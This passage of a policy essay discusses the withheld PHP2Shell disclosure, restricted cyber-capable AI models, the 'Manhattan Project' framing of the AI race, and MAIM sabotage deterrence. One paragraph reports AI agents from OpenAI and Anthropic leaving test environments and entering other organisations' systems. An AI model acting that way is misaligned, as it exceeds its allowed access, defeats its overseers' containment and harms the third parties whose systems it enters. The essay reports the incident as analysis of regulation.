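| 26 October | Attacks have succeeded on decoy servers, with no mass exploitation reported |

The secret held for about two months, then came out before the planned date. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempted attacks before the fixes were ready. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to theirs. The successful attacks SC Media UK reported by 26 October were on servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable.

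Irei (2026) asks in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm was an overreaction. The quiet end of the month doesn't answer that question, because administrators repaired or disconnected so many servers that attackers had fewer targets. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI found the flaws before attackers did. That is also hard to check, because the flaws were more than ten years old and a spy agency that had found them would have kept them secret.

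Defenders did well here partly because administrators could install the fix, a software update, in minutes. The secret had to last only long enough for a few programmers to write the update. Replacing cryptography means changing browsers, bank cards, industrial machines and chips, some of which nobody can update remotely, so a leak two months after the discovery would do far more damage in that case.

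### Models for selected users

Laboratories also restricted whole models in 2026, usually because of the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic began restricting Claude Mythos Preview in April, and by November anyone could download an open model that came close to it. The restriction could therefore have kept that level of hacking skill scarce for about seven months at most, even if Anthropic withheld the model for longer.

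OpenAI tried a narrower restriction. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company said it would broadly release its Astra model "soon". Only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, because OpenAI said Astra had reached its "critical" threshold in that area.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expected any head start for defenders to be short. In late August, they and more than 100 others warned in an open letter that organisations had a "limited window" to strengthen their defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes that window as a matter of months. The expected targets included hospitals and water treatment plants, which are often slow to replace their equipment.

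A restricted model can also do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the EU's AI law exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the law has a gap at the stage when a company knows least about what its model can do.

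### Publicity, privilege and the power to decide

People have suspected since GPT-2 that companies call their models dangerous to advertise them. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discusses the accusation that OpenAI wanted hype, although its author, a former OpenAI intern, was impressed by the model's writing. The digital rights group EFF didn't say whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. Others thought the caution was reasonable. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that faking media had never been so easy, and that researchers had to consider how people might misuse what they release.

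OpenAI argued in 2019 that the AI community would eventually need rules for publication, and that holding back GPT-2 was a way to start practising. It later published the model and its risk analyses, which let outsiders judge the original warning. Most of them would now call it exaggerated, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere, since it had said at the time that it was unsure.

The commercial motive is stronger now. Axios points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for record stock market listings, and have to persuade investors that they are growing fast and governments that their models are safe. A warning about a model's power can help with both. The best test of such a warning for outsiders is whether anyone with no financial stake in the company has confirmed it. British officials confirmed that the undisclosed cryptographic discovery exists, and the PHP developers had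 to repair real flaws. Both warnings therefore have much stronger outside confirmation than the GPT-2 warning had in February 2019.

A company may have sincere reasons for restricting a model and still give some firms an advantage. Firms with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair their own systems first, and the company will tend to choose large customers and partners it already knows. The companies reply that early access is for defenders, and that testing models before release gives them time to act. This explains why the companies restrict access, but not why they should choose the recipients. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests leaving that choice to a neutral "staged release board". Such a board could also reassure outside testers who fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. No such board chose the testers for Mythos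 Preview or Astra.

In cryptography, the American government has taken over some of the decisions about what to hold back. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on code-breaking at the NSA's request. Anthropic has reportedly held back since October and Google since November. The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a first look at any significant finding. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that the government was right to make these decisions. The NSA has since denied that it is slowing AI, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026).

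This answers the complaint that private firms decide alone, but it creates two new problems. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a long pause would use up the defenders' head start. The NSA also has conflicting interests, because it both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones. Its codebreakers can't use a weakness that everyone has repaired, so if the agency learned of one first, it would have a reason to delay telling the people who could repair it.

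## The Manhattan Project as an argument for racing

American officials have used nuclear history to argue for building advanced AI as fast as possible, whereas Stuart Russell and supporters of an IAEA for AI use it to argue for control.

### From a recommendation to a government programme

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, the first of the report's 32 recommendations was for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people at every kind of thinking and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the balance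 of power.

Axios (2025), introducing an interview with two of the commissioners, described a broad wish in both parties to outcompete China and little interest in regulating AI. Later that month Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, visited Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the wartime project had enriched uranium. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) describes the event, a joint session of OpenAI employees and more than 1,000 government scientists. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* quotes his call for a "Manhattan Project 2". He told reporters it was critical "that the United States wins this race", according to the radio station WPLN, and promised to promote nuclear energy at the site, mainly to power AI. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reports that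 Wright repeated the comparison online later that year.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House also linked to the Manhattan Project, according to Caixin's *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026). The mission applies AI to scientific research, so it resembles the commission's proposal more in name than in content. In NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, Wright defends the mission by arguing that a country must lead in energy to lead in AI.

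The Pentagon has adopted similar language. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) notes that the memo uses the phrase "In the AI arms race" in a passage about system architecture, as if the existence of a race needed no argument.

### If someone will build it anyway

The arguments for racing and for caution start from the same premises: a decisive capability is coming, and nobody can make every capable country hold back. Advocates of racing conclude that some country will have it first, so it should be their own.

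Szilard's attempt to keep fission research secret failed in the spring of 1939, and that summer he helped draft the letter in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible. The letter also mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Kadish (2026), in *Protecting America's Future*, opens a piece on Trump's AI strategy with this letter.

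*IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, extends the argument to who should run the race. Private companies still build the leading models, but the chapter predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because "No startup can handle superintelligence".

Even if a technology is hard to contain, racing to build it is wise only if the race has a recognisable finish, the lead lasts long enough to matter, and the winner can control the result.

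### A finish line and a lasting lead

After the Trinity test, everyone at Los Alamos knew they had finished. AI's strategic value grows more gradually, as Kahn and Horowitz argued in AI Frontiers. The commission's definition of AGI does set an endpoint, but it may be the wrong one. Models already outperform experts at some tasks and fail at others, and a government could have a devastating cyberweapon well before it had a system that was best at everything.

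An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute describes how American and British aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters after the Soviet nuclear test of 1949. Even with this evidence, some senior American officials didn't believe that their monopoly was over until they saw more. According to the essay, there will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, and people may take some time to agree that it has arrived.

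The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, and Soviet espionage helped shorten it. It was also less useful than a supporter of racing might expect. During those years, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. The American stockpile was small at first, and President Truman was unwilling to start another war to preserve the monopoly, although some people urged him to. The next lead was shorter, as the Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb of the same two-stage kind in November 1955, three years after Ivy Mike.

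Leads in AI have been even shorter. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States and note that it could stay close by stealing model weights.

The best reply is that AI might speed up its own development. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion" and argue that it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. If capability doubles every six months, a country six months ahead has twice its rival's capability. If automated research made it double every month, the same six-month lead would mean 64 times the rival's capability, until the rival automated its research too. The nuclear record can't rule this out, because atomic bombs couldn't do research. But the argument for racing then depends on a forecast about AI that the Manhattan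 Project doesn't support.

### Keeping control after winning

A bomb is inert until someone sets it off, so the first country to build one could store it safely. According to the Modern War Institute essay, the alignment problem has no nuclear equivalent. People in the Cold War feared that a doomsday device might go off by accident, but it would have had no will of its own. The winner of an AI race may be no better off than the runner-up if it can't align its system.

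This changes the calculation a good deal. Suppose a country has a 70% chance of finishing first if it races and 30% if it holds back, but racing raises the chance that the winner loses control from 10% to 20%. Count finishing first with a controlled system as 100, a rival's doing so as 0, and a loss of control by either side as −L. The average outcomes are

racing: 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 − 0.2L = 56 − 0.2L

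holding back: 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 − 0.1L = 27 − 0.1L

Racing is better only if L is below 290. On these numbers, someone who thinks a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction should race, while someone who thinks extinction would be much worse should hold back, even though that makes defeat more likely. The probabilities are invented, but the example shows that two people can agree about the rivalry and still disagree about racing.

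The scientists of the Manhattan Project also lost control over whether the project continued and how the bomb was used. Many had joined to get the bomb before Hitler. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, once he learned that Germany had no significant bomb programme, but hardly anyone else did. In July 1945, after Germany's surrender, Szilard and about 70 others signed a petition asking the United States not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms. The petition never reached Truman. AI researchers who join a race for a particular reason may likewise find that the project continues after that reason no longer applies.

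### Whether the rival is racing

The German army gave up on a bomb in 1942, just as the American project was expanding. An article on Common Dreams cites this in opposing an AI Manhattan Project, arguing that the threat used to justify the first one had largely subsided. But nobody in Washington could be sure of that in 1942, and a German bomb would have been a catastrophe, so racing was a reasonable precaution. The Americans continued the project even after captured papers had shown, by the end of 1944, how far behind the Germans were.

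The evidence about today's race is mixed. Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the big American laboratories openly aim for AGI or superintelligence, while the top Chinese ones talk about the national goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. China could want to lead in AI without running a crash programme for AGI. Singh adds that nobody outside the laboratories can measure who is ahead, and that those who supply the figures profit from them.

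Others accept the rivalry but doubt that sprinting will win it. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the project's real lessons concern talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying them. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares the competition partly to a marathon, in which each country accumulates the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. On that view, a country that manages risk well gains an advantage over its rivals.

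### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rejected the commission's proposal. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that China would respond if the United States started building a system that might dominate China or escape control, and that a huge secret project would be easy to spot and would invite attack.

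They proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Each major power threatens to disable any rival project that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence. The threats can escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Agents or hackers covertly spoil its training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable its data centres or their power supply.
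4. If all else fails, missiles destroy the data centres.

For this to work, each side has to see enough of the other's chips, data centres and research to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary AI service. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend better intelligence, agreed rules about escalation and, eventually, AI-assisted inspections. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

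Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that MAIM lacks, or may lack, most of them. The table lists their main objections alongside the replies.

| Nuclear deterrence | Objection from Wildeford and Delaney | Reply from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A missile launch is a clear line | AI progress is gradual, so a rival can advance in small steps | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and vague threats can deter too |
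| An attack is visible in time | Developers may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge them | Today's data centres are huge and hot, and inspections could add to what spies learn |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise an attacker's identity | Sabotage works even if nobody knows who did it |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage may fail, and companies can rebuild | Delaying a project and raising its cost is already useful |

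Hendrycks and Khoja make a good point about attribution. MAD punishes an attack after it happens, while MAIM is supposed to stop a project before it succeeds, so the two don't need the same conditions. But a plan to strike early depends more on good warning, and Arnold doubts that the warning would be good enough.

He argues that counting chips can mislead because new algorithms also matter. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025 partly for that reason. Spies may also be unable to follow progress that is too fast or spread over many laboratories. Spying can help a country catch up, which gives its rival a reason to hide more. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and attack. Each side might then strike first because it expects the other to.

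The stable range could be narrow. Suppose a state would lose 100 if a rival came to dominate it and 80 in a war, and that sabotage always works but starts a war 10% of the time. Sabotage then carries an expected loss of 8, so it is worthwhile if the state puts the chance of domination above 8%. At that threshold, 92% of attacks would hit projects that would have failed anyway. If sabotage starts a war 90% of the time, it is worthwhile only when the chance of domination exceeds 72%. If sabotage also fails half the time, it is never worthwhile, and the rival has no reason to believe the threat. Wildeford and Delaney raise this last problem, noting that the United States has said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

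*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) identifies a further weakness in deterrence by sabotage. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote the paper, a state that stops its own project ends up about as badly off as one whose project is destroyed by a rival. A state therefore has little to lose by trying. If sabotage succeeds 90% of the time and winning is worth 100, trying is still the better choice unless a successful attack does the racer more than about 11 in harm beyond the loss of the prize. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racer would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures. This may be enough to deter a cautious government, though probably not one that believes its survival is at stake.

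MAIM's defenders also argue that many of these dangers come from the race itself. Without MAIM, rivals would still spy, misjudge one another and consider attacking, but with fewer agreed rules. This is their strongest reply, and it is a good reason to start talking about rules now, but it doesn't show that governments should plan for sabotage.

### What states have done about rivals' bombs

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which is a better comparison than MAD. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In June 2025 it attacked Iran, and the United States joined about nine days later. None of the three countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but decided against it, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. No state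 has made a major attack on the nuclear programme of a rival that already had the bomb. Governments might take greater risks to stop superintelligence, but they would first have to be convinced that it was close.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recalls an earlier proposal to attack data centres. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Such a strike would enforce an agreement, so everyone would know the limit beforehand. MAIM can begin without an agreement, which makes it quicker to start but easier to misread.

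*Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence promising because it slows both sides, but doubts that it could stop progress for good. If companies protected their projects well against hackers, missiles would be the only deterrent left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) take a different lesson from the Cold War and want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. A country that can ride out a nuclear attack has less reason to strike first, and a country that could survive coming second in AI would likewise have less reason to panic about a rival's progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against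 protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation, so the two strategies conflict over how well to defend data centres. Resilience is the safer strategy if a country can survive coming second, but it offers little if the first superintelligence gives its owner total power.

### Presidents and chief executives

Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to American presidents, who can order a nuclear strike alone. She thinks the comparison helps show the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with that power. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a strike.

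She also points out where the comparison fails. A nuclear strike could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while the harm from a released model comes later. This difference makes it easier to share the decision to release a model. The usual defence of the president's sole authority is that incoming missiles might leave only minutes to respond. A company about to release a model has no such deadline, so it could wait for a regulator or an independent board to agree.

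Gibbons, whose title describes nuclear analogies as "steering AI policy off course", wants to give the American government space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. The Manhattan Project comparison works against such a delay, because it implies that a rival will use the time. The Manhattan Project does show that a government can build a formidable technology quickly if it has to, but the comparison is less helpful for deciding what to do with AI systems that private companies have already built and sold.

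The historian Adam Tooze also thinks the comparison obscures the role of private money. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Slowing AI might cause one, so a government that joins the AI race could find it much harder to leave than Roosevelt or Truman would have.

### Whether to drop the comparison

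One argument for dropping the nuclear analogy is that it encourages dangerous policies. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. Tooze objects instead that the familiar story ends with the West winning the Cold War, so people who tell it reassure themselves and underestimate how new the situation is.

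Nuclear history also supplies arguments for restraint. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, wants to apply the lessons of that history to keep humans accountable for AI. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes from the Manhattan Project that scientists have considerable influence and a duty to use it. The Foundation for American Innovation published a proposal for a Manhattan Project for AI safety, in which the leading companies would share their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules, partly to calm the arms race.

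Rejecting the nuclear analogy wouldn't necessarily slow the race. Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, doubts that a balance of power will bring AI competition to a plateau, and expects a plateau only from control "of the continuum". A government that believed this would have a stronger reason to race than one that expected a nuclear-style stalemate.

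The comparison's effect on policy is a good reason for officials to stop calling AI programmes "Manhattan Projects", since the name suggests a finish line and a controllable prize that AI may not have. But nobody has shown that the commission or Wright would have chosen a slower policy without the slogan, and rivalry with China would have given them a motive to race anyway. The history is still worth studying, because people who know what happened after Trinity are best placed to answer their arguments.
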